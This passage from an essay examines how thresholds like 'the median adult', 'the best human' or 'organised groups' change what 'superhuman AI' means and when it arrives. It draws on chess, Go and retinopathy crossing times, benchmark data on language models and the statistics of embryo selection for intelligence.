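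The compromise works well for one ability. With several, the threshold becomes much harder to reach than "top one percent" suggests. Suppose there are five abilities and that a person's score on one reveals nothing about the other four. The chance of being in the top one percent on all five is then

$$0.01^5 = 0.0000000001,$$

or one in ten billion. Only about 6 billion adults are alive, so there may well be no such person.

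Human abilities are positively correlated, so a person is much more likely to meet several requirements at once than if abilities were independent. The table gives the share of people who would meet various requirements if scores followed bell curves and every pair of abilities had the same correlation.

| Requirement | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median on all five abilities | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
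| Above the median on all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| Top one percent on all five | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Top one percent on all ten | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 106,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the abilities have a correlation of 0.5, around 450,000 adults would be in the top one percent on all five abilities, and around 57,000 on all ten. A reader who sees "99th percentile" may expect one adult in a hundred, which is about a thousand times as many people as would meet that standard on all ten abilities. A law that uses the phrase should specify whether it applies to each ability separately or to an overall score.

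Setting the threshold at the median creates a milder version of the same problem. With ten abilities, only one person in eleven is above the median on all of them, so a system that meets this threshold is already more versatile than most people. Its profile differs from that of a typical adult, who is good at some things and poor at others.

### The best individual

Chalmers's AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. This comparison avoids arguments about who counts as skilled or educated, because it includes everybody. It also marks a real change, because until a machine passes the best person at a task, someone can still do that task better, and a determined employer or government could try to hire that person.

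How high is the threshold? If ability follows a bell curve, the answer depends only on the number of people. Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, give a formula for the expected score of the best of $n$ people, in SDs above the average:

$$z_{\text{best}} \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.5264^{1/n}\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile, written as a fraction, to a position on the bell curve. For 8 billion people, the fraction is 0.99999999992, which only one person in about 12.5 billion would exceed. The corresponding position is about 6.4 SDs above the average, or an IQ of about 196. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives a formula for the distance between the best and the worst of $n$ people, and for 8 billion people half of that distance is also about 6.4 SDs.

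An IQ of 196, like any IQ score, is only a rank, here first out of 8 billion people, and ability may not follow a bell curve so far from the average.

No existing test could identify a person with an IQ of 196, because that score is far outside the data used to set the tests' scales. Those data come from a norming sample, a group of people whose results determine which score corresponds to which rank. For the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test for adults, this sample had 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025). By Chen and Tyler's formula, the highest IQ among 2,020 people should be a little over 151. About one person in 31,600 reaches 160, so there is only about a one in sixteen chance that the sample included anyone at that level.

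Standard IQ tests also run out of difficult questions, at a score of around 160 according to RIOT IQ's *Who is the smartest person in the world*. RIOT IQ sells a test of its own, but it is hard to dispute its point that very few people have ever taken a full IQ test, so the highest scorer on record is almost certainly not the smartest person alive. BBC Science Focus' *This is the highest IQ recorded in the world in 2026* mentions the mathematician Terence Tao as a candidate, but cautions that exceptionally high scores are difficult to validate. Warne's *What does an IQ of 200 mean* traces the famous scores above 200 to the old mental-age method or to unverified legend.

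Even if everybody took a perfect test, the best individual's score would be an unstable threshold. On a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people leads the second best by a little over two IQ points on average, so the threshold would drop by about that much if the leader died or had flu on the day. The top score also depends partly on luck. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* includes a formula for how much the top score varies from one group to another. The paper fits the formula to groups of up to 100 million people. If it also holds for 8 billion, the top score has a standard deviation of about three IQ points, so two equally able populations of that size could easily have top scores several points apart.

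In practice, researchers take "the best human" from a much smaller sample, which makes the threshold less precise. With 2,000 people, the top score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about five points, compared with a little over one point for the 99th percentile and less than half a point for the median. Burnell and colleagues hesitate over a stricter test, in which a system would have to match the best scorer in their sample on every faculty, because they find the uncertainty around a maximum difficult to quantify.

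The top score also rises with the number of people tested, as Gwern explains in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The best of ten random adults has an expected IQ of about 123, the best of 50 about 134 and the best of 100 about 138. A company that wanted to announce its model had beaten the best human could therefore lower the threshold by about 15 points by testing ten people instead of a hundred.

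### The best individual in each field

The person who is best in the world at one thing is very unlikely to be the best at another. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, someone 6.4 SDs above average on the first has an expected score 3.2 SDs above average on the second, and about 5.5 million people would score higher than that. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected score rises, but about 34 people would still exceed it.

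For a system with many abilities, "better than the best human" can mean two things. The system might have to beat the best all-rounder, the person with the highest average across all the abilities, or a composite of the best person at each ability. With five abilities that correlate at 0.5, the best all-rounder among 8 billion people would average about 174 on an IQ-style scale, while the composite would score about 196 on every ability. If the abilities were uncorrelated, the all-rounder's average would fall to about 143, but the composite would still score about 196 on each.

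In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre says he thinks there is no "human level", because people differ so much in their ability to do any given kind of mental work. He defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He points out that no human has this type of intelligence, though a large collection of top experts would if someone could combine them. To help readers imagine this composite, he suggests taking the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they can think of, including scientists, chief executives and writers, and combining them into one person who also speaks 100 languages and never tires.

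His point applies to several definitions that seem to describe one person. Amodei's system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, but no Nobel Prize winner is outstanding in most fields. Good's machine must surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, so it must beat the best poet at poetry and the best mathematician at mathematics, who are different people. Morris and colleagues' level 5 also uses the composite, because a general system at that level does a wide range of tasks better than any human can.

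The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, treats the composite as a stage before superintelligence. It defines a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as one that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median professional scores 60 on some task and the best human scores 80, superintelligence starts at 120. This rule uses two comparison groups and, like Chalmers's AI++, works only on a scale where the size of a gap is meaningful.

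The composite is a sensible choice for anyone who wants to know when human experts will no longer outperform a system in any field. A laboratory that relies on its best chemists to improve on a system's chemistry doesn't need them to write good poetry too. Researchers can also make the comparison one field at a time, using each field's leading practitioners. Each of those comparisons is unstable because it depends on a top score, but if the rule requires the system to win in, say, 90 of 100 fields, leaving out one champion will rarely change the result.

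Because writers choose different comparison groups, they also use "AGI" for different levels of ability. Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at essentially everything, while Genewein and colleagues' AGI is roughly a median human. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their artificial superintelligence. Two people could therefore agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI or something beyond it.

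### Large organised groups

Companies regularly design modern airliners, which no one could do alone in a lifetime. A composite of the best individual at each task leaves out such achievements because each person in it works alone. A system could therefore beat every individual at everything and still be less capable than a company such as Boeing.

Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for superintelligence above the best that a "collective" could achieve, meaning a large, well-coordinated group that could recruit from the entire human population. The group could rely on its best member or on a team of the ideal size, so the threshold can't be lower than the best individual's performance on any task.

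They also give a more concrete minimum. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A group that size is about as large as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also be at least ten times as fast, so if 20,000 experts put in 200,000 person-years over the decade, it would have one year to do better.

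They chose such a high bar to avoid having to draw a precise line between individuals and collectives. That line is especially unclear for machines. A single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be odd to compare all of them with one person. If the system can outperform a human group of any size, nobody needs to decide how many people its copies count as. Aguirre similarly defines superintelligence as outperforming collective human expertise. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, suggests the performance of an expert team as a possible reference point for the top of each of his ten scales.

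A more basic argument for using groups, made in a February 2026 essay in The Conversation, is that human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and everybody depends on language, which people developed together over thousands of years. Groups can outperform even their most capable members if they have diverse perspectives and communicate and coordinate well. Comparing a machine with one person therefore compares it with only a small part of what humans can do.

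This seems a good reason to include groups, though the essay goes further and concludes that claims about AI surpassing human intelligence are more hype than insight. Part of its case, that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, is out of date. *Superminds Test* (2026) studies societies of AI agents that can interact with one another, so machines may benefit from organisation too. A person tested alone also draws on a good deal of collective achievement, including language, education and methods that other people invented.

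Groups do not always outperform their best members. *Superminds Test* defines collective intelligence as a group achieving a better result than any member would have achieved alone. Adding or improving members doesn't guarantee this, because they also have to exchange useful information.

Suppose three people face ten problems. Ann can solve problems 1 to 6, Ben can solve 4 to 8, and Carla can solve only 9. If they recognise a correct solution when one of them explains it, the group solves nine problems, three more than Ann alone. If they accept only answers that at least two of them reached independently, the same group solves only problems 4, 5 and 6, half as many as Ann alone. Real organisations fall between these extremes, and Genewein and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming good coordination.

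That assumption leads to the main objection to their threshold, which is that nobody has ever recruited tens of thousands of ideally coordinated experts, given them ten years and measured the result, let alone for virtually every task. Genewein and colleagues themselves call the groups hypothetical. Their report is about possible routes to superintelligence and doesn't need an exact threshold, but a court or a forecasting platform would have to guess how well the group would have done, and experts' guesses could differ widely.

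Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. Researchers could test this on a small scale by adding experts to a system and seeing whether the results improve. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition because it may set the threshold considerably higher, as people helped by a powerful AI might keep contributing something for a long time. They also feared that readers would take it to mean that humans had become obsolete, even though a system would still need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

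A forecaster who wants a group threshold can use the record of a real group instead. If a research field has published failed attempts on a problem for ten years and a system then solves it, the system has outdone the field on that problem. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Such a result could count as evidence once mathematicians have confirmed it. But unsolved problems are the ones on which human groups have failed, so showing that a system beats groups in general would also require testing it on work that organisations already do well, such as designing an airliner or running a hospital.

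## How far apart the possible thresholds lie

The choice of comparison group hardly affects a forecast if machines cross the range of human ability in weeks, but it can determine whether the forecast is right if they take decades. Suppose someone forecasts "superhuman AI in 2030", and an AI system reaches the level of the median adult in March 2030. If AI outperforms the best human in every field by the end of April, the forecast is right for both the median adult and the best humans. If that takes until 2055, the forecast is right for the median adult but 25 years too early for the best humans.

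### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He draws two lines. The first shows intelligence as most people picture it, with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, and the line extends far to the right of them.

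Yudkowsky's reason is that human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences that made Einstein cleverer were probably minor adjustments. Yudkowsky calls the distance between the two men "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second line at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had reserved that end for things like a computer the size of Jupiter.

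Bostrom discussed the comparison in his 2014 book, and Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, quotes his slogan for it: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." *Plenty of room above us*, an essay from 2011, similarly describes the human level of ability as an accident of evolution, which had to work with slow neurons and skulls small enough to pass through a birth canal.

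Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about how much more intelligent than Einstein a mind could be, but many readers also took it as a prediction about how fast AI would improve. Scott Alexander drew that conclusion in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, he wrote, then for all anybody knows it could match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. This also assumes that a small difference in design takes little time to engineer. Minds far above Einstein's might be possible even if AI takes fifty years to get from ordinary ability to his.

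### How long machines took in games and medicine

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects evidence that the range is wide, starting with differences in output. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were already well above average in their subject, so the gap between the best and the median adult should be larger still. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how common such differences are, or how much of them comes from general ability rather than training.

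Its other evidence is how long machines took to go from weak to outstanding human performance. The group first published rough estimates, then more careful case studies.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | First estimate | Later case study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | top computer rating passes top human rating, 2006 | about 40 years | about 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | respectable amateur, 1952 | win over the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | about 40 years | over 30 years |
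| Go | beginner, by 1987 | win over the top-ranked player, 2017 | about 25 years | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | recent learner, 1998 | win over a strong professional, 2018 | none | about 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below expert, 1996 | level with eight eye specialists, 2016 | none | "around ten years" |
| Image classification | untrained person | trained person | none | 3 years |

The first estimate for chess covers a shorter climb than the later one, from a rating of 1300 to 2800. These are Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from players' results. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

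$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten points for every one that the opponent wins. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. In 2006 the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's, 2851, and the program Rybka passed it with 2902.

Computers rose from 800 to 2902 points in 49 years, or about 43 points a year on average. If progress had been steady, which it surely wasn't, they would have reached the candidate thresholds in these years.

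| Comparison group | Rating | Year reached at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 1973 |
| Professional | 2200 | 1990 |
| Best human | 2851 | 2005 |

Two forecasters in 1960 could have agreed on every fact about the future of computer chess and still given dates 32 years apart for when computers would surpass humans.

Some of the other figures are less reliable. For StarCraft, a fast computer strategy game, Korzekwa (2020) based his starting date on private conversations with people who write programs to play it. His end date is the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over MaNa, a player who seems to have come 13th in that year's world championship series. Korzekwa labels this "superhuman" in his table, but in the text he claims only a broadly high professional level. Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any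 human, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, mostly agreed. If the program is limited to issuing commands at human speed, it plays less well and the crossing ends later.

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives about ten years for AI to cross that range, though its first and last dates are twenty years apart. Even twenty years covers only the top of the human range, because the first program, in 1996, was already close to the specialists. It caught 88.4 percent of cases, against an average of 82 percent for 14 ophthalmologists, but it correctly cleared only 83.5 percent of healthy eyes, against their 95 percent. A clinic that worried mainly about missed cases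 could have declared it superhuman that year. Google's 2016 system caught 97.5 percent of cases and correctly cleared 93.4 percent of healthy eyes, but this didn't establish that medical AI in general had surpassed humans. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

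AI Impacts (2020) reports one exception, image classification, which shows that a crossing can be fast. The slow examples are mostly board games, which are unrepresentative of mental work. Players also vary enormously in how much they have practised, which accounts for part of the gap between beginner and champion.

Go can be used to argue that machines cross the human range slowly or quickly, depending on the starting point. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that machines took more than thirty years to get from beginner to world champion level. Alexander, arguing for a fast crossing, got about twenty years by starting from 1997, when the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. But he also pointed out that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and that one beat the multiple world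 champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Thresholds set at the typical professional and at the best human would therefore have given dates only months apart.

We can also time a single system rather than a field. Kotaku Australia reported that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank in StarCraft II, in just over six weeks, after watching human games and then playing against itself. The field took two decades to produce a system that could learn like that. A forecaster should normally use the field's time, because inventing a good enough method takes most of it. The six weeks become relevant if somebody finds a method for general intelligence that keeps improving without further invention, which is roughly what people who expect a sudden jump have in mind.

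### Rocket cars with broken fuel tanks

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses an analogy to explain how a small difference between brains could take a long time to engineer. In a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, some do several hundred miles an hour and others barely move. Someone is building a new car, which is slower than any of them. The slowest car in the yard has a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a fast rocket car has already gone into it. The new car doesn't have that design behind it, so its builder would be wrong to think that it will soon be racing once it matches the slowest car.

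The smartest humans may likewise be better examples of the same design rather than better designs. Everyone is born with some new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so the human population always carries some. If some of these affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence however hard it is to design a better brain. Grace takes the argument to an extreme with the example of a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living person's. AI passed the level of a dead person long ago but did not then quickly surpass living people.

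This weakens the inference from similar brains to a fast crossing, but AI Impacts says it also weakens the opposite inference. If harmful mutations would produce a wide spread of ability in any case, we can infer very little from the spread about how hard machine progress will be. Shockley's tenfold differences are therefore weak evidence for a slow crossing, and the case for one rests mainly on the historical records. AI Impacts cautions that past crossing times are also less informative if future systems improve in a very different way, for instance by redesigning themselves.

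### Rank, output and engineering effort

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "range", for several distances.

An IQ score reflects how a person ranks against other people. The best mathematician alive and the hundredth best rank almost the same, since both outscore 99.999 percent of people, but the best may prove theorems that the other never could. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that around Einstein's level, a relatively small change in intelligence can make a large difference to what someone accomplishes. If so, people at the top can differ greatly in output even when their percentiles are nearly the same.

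Engineering effort gives another measure of the distance. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that going from 3 SDs below the human average to 3 SDs above it takes nearly a hundredfold increase in effective training compute (the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method). The author found this surprisingly wide, since adults' heights and weights vary by much less than a factor of 100. Even so, the range may take only a few years to cross. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes two years, and at threefold a year it takes a little over four.

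That conversion from IQ to compute is speculative. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* argues that people differ more in what they can do than the usual relation between a model's size and its performance would suggest. It claims that people 3 SDs above average are responsible for most intellectual progress, while those 3 SDs below struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

Barnett also distinguishes competence from the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen would easily beat him at chess, he says, but Carlsen has practised for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly practised at all. With equal practice the gap would shrink a lot. So people may be fairly similar as learners, as the narrow-range view suggests, and still differ hugely in what they have learned. Machines can show the opposite pattern, matching a person in competence while learning much less efficiently. DeepMind's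 AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000, so it learned from each game about 2,000 times less efficiently than he did.

Yudkowsky and AI Impacts can therefore both be right when they say, respectively, that Einstein's brain was built almost exactly like everybody else's and that machines took decades to go from beginner to champion. A forecast has to estimate time, and a small difference in brain design doesn't establish that machines will cross the human range in a few years.

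### Why the range might be so wide

Alexander had found the narrow-range argument "really convincing" until he saw Grace's data. He then considered several ways to reconcile the two.

He likes harmful mutations as an explanation, but thinks they leave too much unexplained. They account for differences among people, but don't explain why those differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

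Perhaps tasks such as chess use the brain in a way it didn't evolve for. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow however fast the computer is. Most people may play chess like that, while grandmasters have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. This would explain why AI moved slowly through the range of human ability in chess, and it predicts faster progress through that range in tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander thought driving was such a task, since it consists of recognising objects and steering around them. But when he was writing, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

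Driving led Alexander to a third possibility, that a system spends years "in the human range" only because its superhuman and subhuman abilities average out there. A computer has better reflexes than any driver and never gets lost, but it may fail when it meets ice or a deer on the road. Alexander reasonably wondered why the average should fall within the human range so often. Still, researchers keep finding the same uneven profile in language models, and it means that a system that takes a long time to cross the human range on an overall score may have crossed it quickly on some abilities and not yet on others.

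Finally, the human range might be enormous. Alexander invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI started at zero and gained 4 points a year, it would reach the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5, the average person after 25 and Einstein after 50. It would spend three quarters of those 50 years within the human range, even though the village idiot is far above any chimpanzee.

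The numbers are made up, and he knows that real ones would depend on the scale. The closest thing to an IQ for animals is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract the scores (5 points against 2), but smaller if we divide them (a factor of 3 against a factor of 5). Chalmers's AI++ has the same problem.

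Alexander saw the enormous range of human intelligence as good news in one respect, because steady AI progress would take a long time to cross it, in science and politics as in chess. The bad news was that evolution produced the range quickly, so intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

### Language models since 2024

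Game-playing programs are specialized, and most of their history predates modern machine learning. Language models are a more relevant test, and they have crossed parts of the range of human ability within years.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) puts people and models on one scale using a statistical method that combines results from many benchmarks. The estimates below use only technical and scientific benchmarks.

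| Group or model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | | 1.54 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | just above 1.54 |
| Domain expert | | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | | 2.97 |
| Top performer | | 4.53 |

Models went from the level of the skilled generalist to that of the domain expert in about a year. The top performer is two points above the domain expert, so at one point a year the best model would reach that level in spring 2027. GPT-5's gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro was slower, 0.27 points in five months, and at that pace models would reach it in spring 2028. These dates are extrapolated from three models, and stronger ones have come out since. But they suggest that models take about four to six years to go from the median adult to the top performer on such tasks, much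 less than the 32 years in the chess table and much more than a few weeks.

Where humans fall on a capability scale depends on which benchmarks it includes. Adding tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines makes the average human look far more capable than on technical work, because a single scale treats the same tasks as difficult for both people and models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore splits capability into four axes. On agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, the best systems were reaching the level of the skilled generalist in summer 2026. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, models had probably passed the average human, and a straight-line trend would take them past the top human tiers in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten statistical runs placed the human groups somewhat differently, which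 would move those dates by anything from a few months to years.

Individual tasks show how much the reference point matters. In July 2025, two systems based on language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gold goes to roughly the top tenth of contestants, who are already among the best mathematicians of school age in their countries. That standard is far above the median adult but below the best professional mathematicians. One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI, reported an early experiment in which an AI was more likely than an average human to persuade people in a debate. The same issue described a test of a Google medical model against 20 primary care doctors, with actors playing the patients. The model did better on 28 of 32 characteristics. An average debater and a primary care doctor represent very different levels of human ability, so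 results like these can't be combined into a single date when AI surpassed humans.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that between 2023 and 2026 models passed documented expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software-engineering tests and structured medical diagnosis. They limit this conclusion to tasks with clear limits and checkable answers, and think that people keep a decisive advantage in working reliably over long periods and learning from few examples. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a review of AI progress in 2025, also found uneven results. Accuracy on one set of ordinary computer tasks rose from roughly 12 percent to 66.3 percent, within 6 percentage points of human performance, but the best model tested could read an analogue clock only half the time, compared with nine times out of ten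 for people.

### Did the narrow-range claim fail?

In 2025 someone posted on social media that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap and attributed this partly to youthful idealism. But he said that the gap still came to about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

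Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the admission. He had long considered the chart the most obvious mistake Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made about AI, and complained that they had never publicly acknowledged it. Another participant replied that the 2008 essay was about how large differences in intelligence could be in principle, and asked what evidence had since counted against that. Shlegeris conceded the point and concluded that he must have misread Yudkowsky as admitting an error about time. Yudkowsky told him that he had read it correctly. Yudkowsky had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, but he hadn't changed his view of how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's.

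That division seems right. Language models have already spent longer than days or weeks between the village idiot and Einstein, though one participant who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute remembered expectations of a crossing about that fast. Their slow climb doesn't show how much room there is above Einstein, which is a separate question.

Some defenders of the chart think it may yet fit a different kind of AI. Language models start by imitating human writing, and the internet has far more writing by ordinary people than by geniuses, so models may have improved quickly to ordinary ability and then slowed down as good examples ran short. A system that learned without imitation might not slow down there. Sceptics answered that measured progress shows no such slowdown. The length of the tasks that models can complete has, if anything, grown faster since developers stopped relying mainly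 on more imitation. The best-supported guess is that the crossing would take several years with current methods, though it could be much faster if the methods change.

Five years is short in the history of AI. It is also the whole difference between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2032.

### When a blurred boundary is good enough

One might reply that none of this matters much, because "smarter than humans" might lack a precise boundary and still apply clearly to some systems and clearly not to others. People can tell noon from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when dusk turns into night.

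In chess, someone could defend any date from 1997 to 2006 as the point when computers overtook the best human players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but a match win doesn't prove that the machine was the stronger player overall, and computers took the lead in ratings only in 2006. Even Rybka's lead of 51 rating points over Kasparov meant an expected score of only 57 points from 100 games. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, while the highest rating any human had ever reached was Carlsen's 2882. If ratings from computer and human events are comparable, that lead of 676 rating points means an expected score of about 98 points from 100 games, and the program was stronger than any individual player it might be compared with.

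The choice of threshold affects the answer to a forecasting question only if the deadline falls between the dates when machines pass the lowest and highest thresholds. In the simplified chess history above, machines pass the average player in 1973 and the best human in 2005. If the question is whether computers would surpass humans by 1970, the answer is "no" under every threshold in that table. For 2010 it is "yes" under every threshold, and for 1990 it depends on the threshold. A forecaster who expects AI to pass the median adult around 2028 and the best humans around 2034 can leave "superhuman" fairly loosely defined in a question about 2060, but not in one about 2031.

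Chess is also a favourable case because it is one ability. A system with uneven abilities may be much further along in mathematics than in reading clocks, and waiting doesn't settle how it compares with humans overall unless its weak abilities catch up too.

If lawmakers want a rule to take effect before machines clearly surpass everyone, it has to take effect while reasonable people still disagree about whether they have. If the crossing takes five years and a regulator needs two years to set up inspections, a regulator that waits until nobody disputes the case won't have inspections ready until two years after the crossing ends.

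## How much biotechnology could raise human intelligence, and how soon

Forecasters who estimate when machines will cross the range of human intelligence usually assume that the range will stay the same. Biotechnology might one day raise the top of that range, which would also raise a threshold set at "the best human". How much this matters depends on how large the gains are, how many people get them and when those people grow up. So far, companies sell only one method, embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose an embryo based on genetic test results.

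### How embryo selection works

A doctor collects eggs, a laboratory fertilises them, and the embryos grow for a few days. Technicians then take a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. Until recently they could look only for abnormal chromosomes and single mutations with large effects. Reading variants across the whole genome is now feasible and affordable, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*.

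A company can give each of a couple's IVF embryos a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score first. This process doesn't alter any genes, so the couple could have had the same child without it.

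The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is about

$$E(n) \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of embryos, $E(n)$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in SDs, and $r^2$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The 15 converts SDs into IQ points. The division by 2 is there because the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings. The other half is between families, and no choice among one couple's embryos can make use of it.

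Suppose a genetic score predicts 10 percent of the variation in IQ ($r^2 = 0.10$). Half of that predicted variation occurs among one couple's embryos, so the SD of their predicted IQs is $15 \times \sqrt{0.05}$, or 3.35 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, a gain of about 5 points. With an $r^2$ of 0.33, the gain is about 9 points. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* treats 9 points as the upper limit for ten embryos, based on the estimate that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in existing intelligence scores.

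| Embryos | $r^2$ = 0.05 | $r^2$ = 0.10 | $r^2$ = 0.33 | $r^2$ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

The last column corresponds to the assumptions of *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which calculated what an ideal score could achieve. It assumed that genetic differences between siblings have an SD of 7.5 points and that the score captures them in full. It put the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 11.5 points, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which calls this the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Shulman and Bostrom still expected the effects over the following 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

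Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain in intelligence, because improvements on the best embryo so far become rarer and smaller as the number grows.

### Why real gains are smaller

If people with certain genetic variants tend to stay in education longer, they also tend to raise their children in homes with more books, and in a study of unrelated people both effects will appear to come from the variants. Siblings grow up in the same home, so the part of the prediction that reflects the home doesn't help in choosing between them. If a score predicts 10 percent of the variation among unrelated people but only the equivalent of 5 percent among siblings, the gain from choosing among ten embryos drops from 5.2 points to 3.6.

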